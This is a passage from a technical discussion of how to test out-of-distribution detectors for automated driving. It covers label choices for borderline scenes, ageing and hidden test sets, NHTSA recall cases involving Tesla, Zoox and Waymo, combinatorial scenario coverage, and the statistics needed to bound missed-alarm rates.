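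*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) takes up the argument and adopts the error label because it avoids the ambiguity. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a signal based on a classifier's uncertainty indicates which known class fits an image best, not whether the image comes from outside the training distribution. On this view, a benchmark that labels images by their origin tests such signals on something they don't measure.

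Dario and colleagues, including Guérin, come closest to defending the other labels. They accept the many false alarms in fog and noise because such images should be rare and rejecting them is a reasonable precaution. They also found that a monitor built to detect wrong predictions can be bad at it. In the heaviest noise, the monitor that uses the network's internal features caught only 6% of the errors, while the one that compares image properties caught all of them. A team can therefore score every monitor by wrong predictions and still choose one that uses only the input.

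The error label needs to change before it can be used for street scenes. Each image in Dario and colleagues' test contained one runway, and they counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew a false box. A street scene may contain 30 road users. If a network detects each one with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, it finds all 30 in only 55% of frames. Under the same rule, the signal would have to fire in the other 45%. The team would have to limit the label to errors that matter, such as a missed pedestrian within braking distance.

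The right label also depends on what the vehicle does with the alarm. If the alarm triggers braking, errors near the car's path seem to be the right label. If it selects recordings for later training, the label should mark unfamiliar scenes, which are useful even when the network handles them correctly. If it is meant to detect that the car has left its ODD, a third label is needed to mark scenes outside the ODD. Storing all three labels with each scenario takes little extra work once the images have been annotated, and it lets the team report which test a detector passed.

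### Labels for borderline scenes

People often disagree about scenes near a boundary, and a single yes-or-no label doesn't record this disagreement. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, two annotators separately judged each image as unfamiliar, familiar or ambiguous. If they disagreed, a third joined them, and the image counted as ambiguous unless all three then agreed.

Rozumnyi and colleagues excluded 980 ambiguous images, 38% of the total, from their experiments. Even firm labels from the earlier project proved unreliable. Of the 474 images it had labeled as belonging to no known class, the new annotators found a known class in 197. These were difficult images, so the rate would be lower for typical street scenes, but borderline sets are deliberately made up of difficult images.

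The same detector can get quite different results depending on how a test handles borderline scenes. In this invented example, five engineers judge six scenes in fog, the performance ODD ends at a visibility of 250 metres, and the signal fires at scores above 0.5.

| Scene | Visibility (m) | Votes for "out-of-domain" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0 of 5 | 0.1 |
| B | 280 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |
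| C | 260 | 2 of 5 | 0.6 |
| D | 240 | 3 of 5 | 0.4 |
| E | 200 | 4 of 5 | 0.7 |
| F | 100 | 5 of 5 | 0.9 |

- **Majority vote.** Scenes D, E and F call for an alarm. The signal misses D and fires wrongly on C, so both error rates are one third.
- **A third label.** Scenes on which fewer than four engineers agree count as borderline and drop out. C and D disappear, and the signal makes no errors.
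- **A tolerance band.** If the visibility sensor is accurate to 20 metres, the team accepts either response between 230 and 270 metres. C and D drop out again.
- **Graded targets.** The score should rise as visibility falls. Of the 15 possible pairs of scenes, 14 are in the right order and only C and D are reversed.

With the third label or the tolerance band, the team avoids scoring the detector arbitrarily on borderline scenes, but it also excludes the scenes it compiled to study the boundary. A graded target keeps those scenes but doesn't establish whether the alarm comes early enough, so the team still needs a threshold test on the clear cases. Reporting the excluded scenes separately would at least show how the signal behaves on them.

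*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) grades image classification test images by their degree of semantic and covariate shift from the training data, which avoids having to decide where out-of-distribution begins. Most detectors improved as the semantic shift grew, while some also reacted to strong changes in appearance alone. The grades contain errors too, because they come from CLIP, whose image and text representations don't match perfectly.

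Driving researchers have tried only some of these options. STU's annotators left doubtful points "unlabeled", which is a form of the third label. Schmidt and colleagues' three fog densities are a graded test of appearance, but not of unknown objects. Engineers interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues described disagreements among annotators, but the published driving sets seem to record one answer per object without the individual votes. No one seems to have tried a tolerance band tied to measurement error.

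### How a test set ages

A correct label can become wrong when the training data changes. The carnival procession is out of distribution only until the team adds recordings of carnivals to the training data. If the old label stays after that, a good detector will appear to fail, much as Balachandran's detector did with the memos.

Replacing the network's pretrained part can have a similar effect, even if nobody adds a scene. Krumpl and colleagues point out that one set of out-of-distribution images for ImageNet comes from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that developers often use for pretraining, and warn that this can make detectors look better than they are. The COCO and OpenImages photographs in *FindMeIfYouCan* have been public for years, so large pretrained models may have learned from them too. Teams often can't check, because developers don't always publish the images they trained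 these models on.

Widening the ODD directly reverses labels. If the designers of the runway detector extended its ODD to fog, the foggy images would no longer require an alarm, except for the roughly one fifth in which the aircraft's position was outside the permitted range. Even if the monitor had fired on all of that fifth, it would also have fired on at least 93% of the rest, and those alarms would now be false. The same monitor would fail the ODD test it had passed, on the same images.

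| Change | Label "unlike the training data" | Label "outside the ODD" | Label "wrongly predicted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar scenes join the training data | may become "familiar" | stays | needs a new check |
| A new pretrained model replaces the old one | may become doubtful | stays | needs a new check |
| Designers widen the ODD | stays | reverses for scenes in the added part | stays until the network changes |

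Storing the facts behind a label is safer than storing the label alone. If each scenario comes with its visibility, light level, objects and recording date, a program can compare it with the current ODD and training data. The team then has to review only the scenarios whose labels change. Scenarios that are no longer out-of-domain remain useful as tests for false alarms.

### Hidden test sets

Keeping test data secret slows some of this ageing, because developers can't train on the scenes or tune a threshold to them. The gap between public and hidden scores on STU suggests how much a public score can overstate a detector's performance, although the two parts may also differ in difficulty. Renewing the objects regularly, as Fishyscapes does, slows the ageing further.

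Keeping a test set secret doesn't help if similar pictures are already in a pretrained model's training data, which is likely for web images of common objects. Photos that a team takes itself are safer. Krumpl and colleagues built a dataset of 3.1 million images by dropping grain, nuts, glass and other materials past the camera of an industrial sorting machine, one class at a time. Each image shows a different physical object. The supplier provides the class, so nobody has to recognise the object in the picture to label it. Staged road scenes have the same advantage, because the team knows what it put on the road.

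Repeated submissions also make a hidden test set less reliable. Suppose a detector misses 10% of the scenes that call for an alarm, and it passes if it misses no more than five of 100 such scenes in the hidden set. It has a 6% chance of passing by luck. If developers submit 20 equally poor detectors whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 69%. Versions of one detector make similar errors, so the chance would be lower, but organisers still have good reason to limit submissions and replace scenes regularly.

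Outsiders can't audit a hidden test set. Montoya and colleagues found the people and dining tables because they could look at the photographs. In a hidden set, the same errors would keep lowering the scores of good detectors without anyone outside noticing. Organisers who regularly replace their scenes can publish the retired ones so that others can check how reliable the labels were.

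## Evidence from vehicles in service

Manufacturers also keep most of their own test scenes secret, but when a vehicle fails on the road, some details become public. In the United States, companies have to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, which publishes the reports and can demand further documents. The cases from December 2025 to November 2026 involve glare, smoke, floodwater, closed lanes, police hand signals and unlit traffic lights. A competent expert would probably list most of these without the records, but the records also describe how vehicles behaved when they encountered them.

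### Tesla's detector for degraded camera images

One investigation directly concerns an OOD signal in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that a person must supervise and take over from when it reaches its limits. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, then added software meant to recognise when the camera's view has become too poor and warn the driver. This software is a detector for covariate shift, with the driver as the fallback.

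NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of those FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Signal A also fired too late in the invented fog test. Stocco and colleagues required more than four seconds' notice, so they would have scored such last-moment warnings as missed alarms.

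Tesla started work on an update to the detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time.

The next stage of the investigation, which NHTSA (2026) opened in March, covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. In July the regulator sent Tesla a list of questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that would serve well as a checklist for auditing any OOD test. For both the older "Vision Failsafe" and its successor, the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", it asks for:

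- the size of the training, validation and test sets, and how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust each contains
- the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed alarms, and the threshold
- ten randomly selected examples of every condition that triggers the failsafe.

NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. It asks whether changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility also increased missed detections. The letter contains no error rates. Tesla had until 12 August to answer.

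A system can correctly detect that its perception is degraded and still fail to alert the driver. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked what evidence supported the changes.

The boundary of the domain is also unclear. NHTSA confronts Tesla with public statements, including Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions" and the company's claim that it "can drive in whiteout conditions". Taken literally, these claims would put all fog inside the performance ODD, so no test could include out-of-domain fog. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility is more practical. It covers anything that obscures the view and that the vehicle can't clear. This excludes ordinary rain and darkness, since the vehicle has wipers and headlights.

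### Smoke, water and closed lanes

A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so it has to respond by itself. On 20 June 2026 an empty vehicle from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. After entering, the vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee guided it back out, and first responders then used cones to block two of the three through lanes. Zoox describes the incident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), a form that the company fills in and NHTSA publishes. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the incident in Las Vegas.

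Zoox recalled the software in 105 vehicles because it may fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke. The new version improves an "existing capability", so the old one already had some means of detecting smoke. That suggests Zoox had thought of the hazard but hadn't tested it on enough kinds of smoke scene.

In April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the vehicle detected water that might be too deep, slowed down, and drove on. Waymo doesn't reveal whether the vehicle used a dedicated water detector or a more general signal. Either way, it would have passed a test that checked only whether it detected the hazard.

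Waymo's first remedy was to narrow the operational design domain (ODD), using weather-related controls and new map data to keep its vehicles away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This put some flooded roads outside the ODD, although the flooding and the perception network were the same as before.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo vehicles failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove into freeway construction zones. On a single day in May, seven more vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo says that in those seven events the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Because the explanation uses "and/or", nobody outside the company can tell how many of the seven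 were perception failures.

By 29 June all of Waymo's driverless vehicles had new software that recognises construction zones better and slows down when the vehicle may be in one. But eight more vehicles entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, adds that the first eight did not correctly recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. The last three entered closed lanes after Waymo had restricted its operations to avoid them.

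Whatever scenes Waymo used to check the June software evidently didn't represent these closures well enough. The update may still have helped, since the published accounts don't include the number of closed lanes the vehicles avoided.

### Which part of the vehicle failed

Some incidents that look like perception failures have little to do with unfamiliar input. According to Tiền Phong, a Waymo vehicle stopped in May 2026 when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. The newspaper reports that crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction ahead looked clear, and the vehicle moved off and collided with another that came out from behind an obstruction. The software had recognised the officer's signal correctly but didn't retain it. There was no reason for a camera-based OOD score to rise, because a clear junction is a very common image.

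School buses are a similar case. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo vehicles that stopped or were stopping for a bus with flashing red lights, then proceeded too early. The report also mentions features that keep the vehicles from holding up priority traffic, which suggests that a driving rule caused the error. Waymo finished updating the software in November 2025. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA began examining a year later whether the fix had worked, since most of the violations had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

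| Case | What the vehicle did | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, poor visibility | Gave no warning or a very late one | OOD signal |
| Zoox, smoke | Drove in, then braked hard | Detecting the smoke, responding to it, or both |
| Waymo, flooded road | Detected the water, slowed and drove on | Driving rule |
| Waymo, ramp closures | Drove past the signs | Recognition |
| Waymo, lanes behind cones | Drove between the cones | Recognition, priorities, or both |
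| Waymo, police officer | Stopped, then moved off | Memory |
| Waymo, school buses | Stopped or slowed, then proceeded too early | Driving rule |

The last column is an interpretation of short and sometimes vague descriptions. It still matters for compiling a test, because a team that turned all seven cases into out-of-domain scenarios would blame its OOD signal for the planning software's mistakes. The team might then lower the threshold until the signal fired at every clear junction.

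### Stopping and asking for help too often

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the many simultaneous requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service.

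Testing one dark junction at a time would not have revealed this. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 20 remote assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 requests a minute. If each of 600 cars reaches a dark signal every five minutes, the fleet meets 120 a minute. The assistants can keep up if a quarter of the cars ask for help, which makes 30 requests a minute. If half of them ask, there are 60 requests a minute, and the queue at first grows by 20 cars a minute. A rate of unnecessary alarms that is harmless on an ordinary day can therefore block a city during a power cut. Stanford CIS also notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so it may have mattered which car got its answer first.

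Waymo's remedy is to send its vehicles information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively. That seems sensible, because a camera at one junction can't show whether a single lamp has failed or a third of the city has no power.

Planning software can also cause unnecessary stops. In 2022, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, showed that overcautious planning could make driving software stop the vehicle for harmless objects beside the road, such as cardboard boxes and bicycles. In an earlier Zoox case, which NHTSA investigated in 2024, the software wrongly predicted a collision with a road user approaching from behind and braked too hard. Raising the threshold of an OOD signal would probably not fix either fault.

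### Whether an emergency scene is an edge case

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about a pattern of vehicles interfering with first responders. Vehicles had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to recognise flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said such scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". He called the inability to handle them a functional insufficiency, a term that ISO 21448 also uses. *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (Axios, 2026) notes that the letter followed several prominent incidents involving Waymo vehicles.

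Morrison seems to object to using "edge case" as an excuse. Under Rahmani and colleagues' definition, a fire scene can be an edge case that the developer still has to handle.

The companies don't use the term in their smoke, flood and construction reports, but they stress rarity elsewhere or in other words. Zoox says the smoke incident is the only event of its kind it has experienced. Waymo attributes the November recall over closed lanes to what The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* calls "unusual circumstances". However, Zoox's statement is about how often its vehicles failed, while Morrison is talking about how often the scenes occur. One failure would be a good record if Zoox vehicles had met a thousand comparable smoke scenes, but a 100% failure rate if they had met only one.

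The label also affects what counts as a safe response. Morrison complains about vehicles that block ambulances as well as those that drive into fire scenes, so stopping in the lane doesn't solve the problem, even if the detection signal was correct. A test scenario for an emergency scene should therefore specify where the car may stop.

### What the crash figures and public records leave out

Waymo's broader defence is its crash record. The company claims that its vehicles outperform comparable human benchmarks and greatly reduce crashes with injuries, and in December 2025 it cited more than 100 million driverless miles. This may well be true, but none of the eleven closed-lane events in the autumn led to a collision, so a crash rate would not include them. California's regulator still barred Waymo from the state's freeways over such events. Because most driving is ordinary, a low overall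 crash rate provides little evidence of how a perception system copes with smoke.

The recall reports don't fill this gap. The form has fields for the cause of the defect and for any warning that can occur, but both are empty in the reports on smoke, floods and construction zones. The warning field is probably meant for signs that a driver could notice, so a blank doesn't prove that the vehicle had no OOD signal or that the signal stayed low. Only the Tesla documents describe such a signal in any detail.

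Requests for remote help are the closest thing to a public record of a vehicle's uncertainty. However, US Senator Markey (2026) investigated the practice and found that companies differ widely in their policies, standards and staff qualifications. A low number of requests could mean that the vehicle rarely registers uncertainty, that it drives competently, or that the company discourages requests.

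Public incidents are also a selected sample, because a crash or a vehicle blocking firefighters attracts more attention than a car that overlooks something and passes it safely, which usually goes unnoticed. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. The 7,000 dark signals are unusual because they provide a total number of encounters with which to compare the number of problems. For the other cases, the records can show that a weakness exists, but not the share of missed alarms.

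### From one smoke scene to a family of scenarios

The Zoox incident is a good starting point for test scenarios because the sequence of events is short and clear. The recall report doesn't give the vehicle's speed or the density of the smoke, so the team with the hypothetical pedestrian detector has to choose both. The team assumes a speed of 40 km/h, a delay of half a second and braking at 3 metres per second squared. The car needs about 26 metres to stop, so the signal has to rise while the car is still at least that far from the smoke. The Zoox vehicle braked hard only after it had entered the scene.

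The team places a dummy wearing firefighting gear behind ten metres of smoke. The smoke lets through a fraction e^(−10β) of the light, where β is the density of the smoke per metre.

| Scenario | β | Light through the smoke | Behind the smoke | Expected signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless twin: wind blows dense smoke away from the road | 0 across the lanes | 100% | empty road | low |
| Step 1 | 0.01 | 90% | dummy | low |
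| Step 2 | 0.05 | 61% | dummy | high if the network misses the dummy |
| Step 3 | 0.1 | 37% | dummy | high if the network misses the dummy |
| Step 4 | 0.2 | 14% | dummy | high if the network misses the dummy |
| Incident | 0.4 | 2% | dummy and fire engine | high |
| Incident, nobody there | 0.4 | 2% | empty road | high |

The harmless version of the scenario contains as much smoke as the incident, but the smoke never crosses the lanes. A detector that flags this version is reacting to any visible smoke and would stop the car for a bonfire in a garden.

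The last row is easy to label wrongly. If the network reports a free road, its prediction is correct, so a team that counts an alarm as valid only when the prediction is wrong would label this one false. But the road can't have been visible in the network's input, so the prediction was correct by luck, and the car should slow down whether the prediction is right or wrong.

Smoke also needs its own series because results from fog may not apply to smoke. Fog fills the whole picture, whereas a bank of smoke may cover only a small part of it. A signal that averages over the image, as Schmidt and colleagues' density estimate does, could stay low even when smoke completely hides the road ahead. A visibility sensor on the car would measure clean air until the car entered the smoke.

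The team then repeats the series with cones across two lanes, as first responders had placed them at the real scene. If the car stops in time only when the cones are there, it depends on someone having put them out.

Once developers use the incident to repair the software, the exact scene mainly tests whether the repair lasts. The team should hide some of the other steps from the developers, along with variations in wind, daylight and the position of the fire engine. For Waymo's closed lanes, an equivalent variation would block the lane with a patrol car or a construction vehicle instead of cones.

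## How much of the road a scenario set can cover

A team that has turned one smoke incident into seven scenarios still has to decide when its whole set is large enough. Developers like to answer with a coverage figure, but "coverage" can refer to four separate questions:

- Does the set contain every condition on the team's list, such as dusk?
- Does it contain the combinations, such as dusk with rain and a half-hidden pedestrian?
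- Does it contain conditions that nobody listed?
- If the signal works at visibilities of 100 and 150 metres, does it also work at 120?

Covering the list alone is easy, but the other questions are much harder. Suppose the team with the hypothetical pedestrian detector describes each scenario by ten attributes, such as visibility, light and distance, and divides each attribute into four values. Every scenario has one value of each attribute, so four scenarios can show all 40 values once.

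### Combinations of listed conditions

Ten attributes with four values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Combinatorial testing requires only that every combination of values of any t attributes appear somewhere in the set, where t is a number the team chooses. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) defines t-way coverage as the share of these t-attribute combinations that the set contains.

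With t = 2, which testers call pairwise coverage, there are 45 pairs of attributes with 16 pairs of values each, or 720 value pairs in total. A single scenario covers 45 of these value pairs, so the set can stay small.

| Attributes combined (t) | Combinations to cover | Scenarios needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4 |
| 2 | 720 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 4,096 |
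| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

The set needs at least 4ᵗ scenarios because each scenario can show only one combination of any given t attributes. The actual number is usually somewhat higher. For pairs, 28 well-chosen scenarios are enough.

A smaller example shows what pairwise coverage guarantees. With three attributes of two values each, four scenarios cover all 12 pairs:

| Scenario | Visibility | Light | Pedestrian |
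|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | day | in full view |
| 2 | clear | dusk | half hidden |
| 3 | fog | day | half hidden |
| 4 | fog | dusk | in full view |

If fog and dusk together are enough to cause a missed alarm, scenario 4 will reveal it. But if the alarm is missed only when the pedestrian is also half hidden, the team won't find the failure, because no scenario combines all three conditions.

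How much this matters depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a failure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied this in ordinary software between 1999 and 2004. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two parameters caused most failures, and practically none involved more than six. NIST therefore recommends covering all combinations of four to six parameters, though it doesn't promise that this finds every defect.

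It's unclear whether the rule that a few interacting factors cause most failures holds for perception networks. NIST's example of a fault occurs when "altitude = 0 AND volume < 2.2", which looks like a condition in a program. A network has no such line of code for fog, and its output depends on many pixels at once. *TestifAI* (2026), which is about testing deep-learning systems, describes the rule as an assumption of the method.

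The guarantee also depends on how the team defines its attributes, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) explains for systems that answer questions about images. In the driving example, if the team treats "dense fog" as one value of a weather attribute, full pairwise coverage guarantees a scenario with dense fog and a child. If the team treats the kind of weather and its intensity as separate attributes, dense fog with a child is a combination of three values, and a scenario set can reach 100% pairwise coverage without including it.

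### Conditions without a name

Testing all 1,048,576 combinations would still miss the carnival procession if none of the ten attributes describes costumes. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) therefore describes the choice of parameters and values as the key to combinatorial testing. A coverage percentage also leaves out the hazardous scenarios that ISO 21448 calls unknown, and it can't show how many there are.

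Coverage measures for recorded data have the same limitation. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, use tags to describe scenarios collected from driving data and ask whether those scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the ODD. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, object that experts have to choose the tags and that the method can't detect a scenario for which no tag exists.

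Some differences between images have no name, such as a faint pattern that one camera's compression leaves in images of wet asphalt. Researchers have tried to cover these differences by examining the network itself. Neuron coverage, for example, measures which of the network's internal units a test set activates. But *M$^3$-Test* cites earlier work in which higher neuron coverage was not reliably associated with finding more defects.

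*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes another attempt that starts from a latent space, a compressed numerical representation that a model learns from images. The method divides this space into regions of equal density, chooses combinations of regions as in combinatorial testing, and generates an image for each combination. These images could vary in details that nobody can name. However, the model learns the space from existing images, so a sight that is missing from all of them may have no region of its own.

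### Between two tested points

Testers of conventional software divide a parameter into ranges and assume that every value within a range gives the same result. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) gives a braking example in which it shouldn't matter whether the tester picks 3.1 or 4.9 km/h from the range of 0 to 5 km/h.

For neural networks, the assumption is weaker: scenes in the same group need only have the same probability of failure. The team keeps dividing groups until this seems likely. Wiesbrock (2026) concedes in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that hardly anyone could do this systematically with realistic resources.

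In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) also say that the brittleness of neural networks makes it harder to generalize from sampled scenarios to a whole ODD. For example, on Schmidt and colleagues' foggy obstacle images, U3HS raised more false alarms in the lightest fog than in clear air or the densest fog, so testing only clear air and the densest fog would have missed its worst result.

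Testing each range at several random values is therefore better than testing only its middle, but estimating the missed-alarm rate precisely still takes many scenarios. If the signal rises in all 20 random scenarios from one range, its missed-alarm rate there could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

### Estimating what nobody has recorded

A team can estimate how often it will meet a type of scenario it hasn't seen before. The estimate, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) explains, is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. It comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked on a similar problem while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War.

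Suppose the team sorts 10,000 randomly recorded clips into types of scene, and 40 types occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate is 40/10,000, so about one future clip in 250 should belong to a type that isn't in the collection. Zoox's smoke incident, which the company described as the only event of its kind, is the sort of single occurrence this method counts. The estimate doesn't show how many types are missing or how dangerous they are.

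*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the expected squared error for the least favourable distribution at about 0.61/n, where n is the number of observations. For 10,000 clips, the typical error is about 0.8 percentage points, twice the estimate in the example. The error is smaller for most distributions, but the result assumes independent observations from one fixed distribution, and driving data easily break this assumption. If the recording software cuts every encounter into two clips, no type occurs only once, so the estimate falls to zero even though the road has not changed.

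One example of a type isn't enough to test the OOD signal, because a single smoke clip can't show how often the signal misses smoke. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea by setting a minimum number of examples per type, so that the estimate includes types with too few examples as well as those with none. The paper applies this to small sensing devices, not to vehicles.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, approach the question as a coupon collector's problem. Someone who collects football pictures in sealed packets can calculate how many to buy for a good chance of a complete set. Hauer and colleagues treat types of traffic scenario as the pictures:

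1. They count how often each known type occurs in the recordings.
2. They add one imaginary type that nobody has seen and give it a probability.
3. They simulate random draws until every type, including the imaginary one, has appeared.
4. They repeat this many times and find the number of draws that is enough in, say, 99% of the simulations.

In one example, a highway collection has 50,000 samples of 45 types. In the simulation, an unseen type with a probability of one in 10,000 requires 46,561 samples, so the collection counts as complete at that level. A probability of one in 100,000 requires 512,982 samples, so recording has to continue.

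A short calculation gives almost the same answers. If an unseen type has probability p, the chance that it does not appear in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 1% after about 46,050 samples for p = 1/10,000 and about 460,500 for p = 1/100,000. The published figure of 512,982 is probably too high, since all the known types in that example are common enough to appear long before then.

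Hauer and colleagues conclude that the number of known types hardly matters. Roßberg and colleagues found the opposite with recordings of German highways. They used a network to sort 9,841 three-second scenarios into categories and asked how many samples they would need to find, with 95% confidence, an unseen category that has a probability of one in 1,000.

| Categories | Samples needed | Complete with 9,841 scenarios? |
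|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | yes |
| 128 | 29,986 | no |
| 253 | 35,773 | no |

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because the number of samples needed depends on the rarest category. Finer sorting produces categories with very few members, and a category with a single member has an estimated probability of 1/9,841, which alone would require about 29,500 samples. Hauer and colleagues found a similar increase in the number required, from about 3,000 to 46,007, in their one example with very rare known types. It is still awkward for a safety argument that the same recordings can be complete or incomplete depending on a setting in the sorting software.

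Both calculations assume independent samples, but a test car may drive the same route every morning. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. Three of their four distributions are also invented. Roßberg and colleagues balanced their data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane were about equally common, so the frequencies in their data don't match those on the road.

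Sorting scenarios into categories can also hide new types. Roßberg and colleagues' network assigns every scenario to the nearest existing category, so even a completely new one would be labelled as a known type. Its input consists only of the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so fog, smoke and giraffe costumes can't form a category.

### When surprises hardly ever repeat

All these methods work best when a moderate number of types accounts for most surprises. The safety engineer Philip Koopman has argued that automated driving may instead have a heavy tail, in which a huge number of very rare types together cause a substantial share of the surprises. The table compares two invented roads on which a vehicle meets a surprise equally often.

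| | Few types | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown types | 10 | 10,000 |
| Frequency of each type | once in 100,000 hours | once in 100 million hours |
| Surprises in the first million hours | about 100 | about 100 |
| Types found in that time | practically all 10 | about 100 |
| Surprises left after the team deals with every type found | almost none | 99% |

On the road with a heavy tail of rare surprises, a million hours of recording and repair reduce surprises by only 1%. The team could use the Good–Turing count to tell which kind of road it has. Nearly every recorded type of surprise will have occurred several times if there are few types, but only once if the tail is heavy.

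Estimating how often the rarest scenarios occur requires assumptions beyond the existing data. At a workshop, Svanberg and Kalisvaart (2021, *Approaches for identifying, collecting and sharing edge cases*) listed extrapolation as one possible way to find edge cases, but noted that it requires assuming a type of distribution and handles only one parameter at a time. It might help estimate how often visibility falls below 20 metres, but not how often a ladder lies on the road in such fog.

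A heavy tail makes lists of known edge cases less useful, but it strengthens the case for an OOD signal, which can fire without identifying the type of edge case. The team can freeze the signal and test it on each surprise the first time it occurs, provided an independent trigger recorded the surprise. If the signal rose in 90 of the 100 surprises, 90% is a fair estimate for the next hundred, even though almost none will be of the same type.

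### What a clean result proves

If the signal rises in all 300 scenarios that call for an alarm, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the missed-alarm rate is below about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 4.9%. Patel and Jung use the same calculation for wrong detections. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires 2,995 scenarios with no missed alarms, and lowering it to 0.01% requires 29,956.

Demanding a perfect score keeps the test short but rejects many good signals. A signal that misses only 0.5% of the scenarios has a 22% chance of getting through 299 of them without a miss. Wiesbrock gives a formula for a fairer test that permits some failures. If p is the failure rate the team expects and p₀ the limit, the number of scenarios should be at least

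n = (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²,

where α is the risk of rejecting a system with rate p, β is the risk of accepting one with rate p₀, and the z values come from the normal distribution. For p = 0.5%, p₀ = 1%, α = 20% and β = 5%, this gives about 1,990 scenarios.

The permitted number of failures also needs checking. Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate that 9,326 tests with at most 513 failures would support a claimed failure rate of 5%, plus or minus half a percentage point. A system with a true failure rate of 5.5% would have about an even chance of passing this test.

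These numbers apply only if each scenario is drawn independently and at random from the situations in which the signal should fire. Hand-picked edge cases are neither independent nor representative of those situations.

The scenarios in a set aren't independent, because teams build variations of the same scenes. If the 300 scenarios are 25 versions each of 12 basic scenes, and all versions of a scene succeed or fail together, the team has only 12 independent results. Even with no missed alarms, the team can then conclude with 95% confidence only that the missed-alarm rate is at most 22%.

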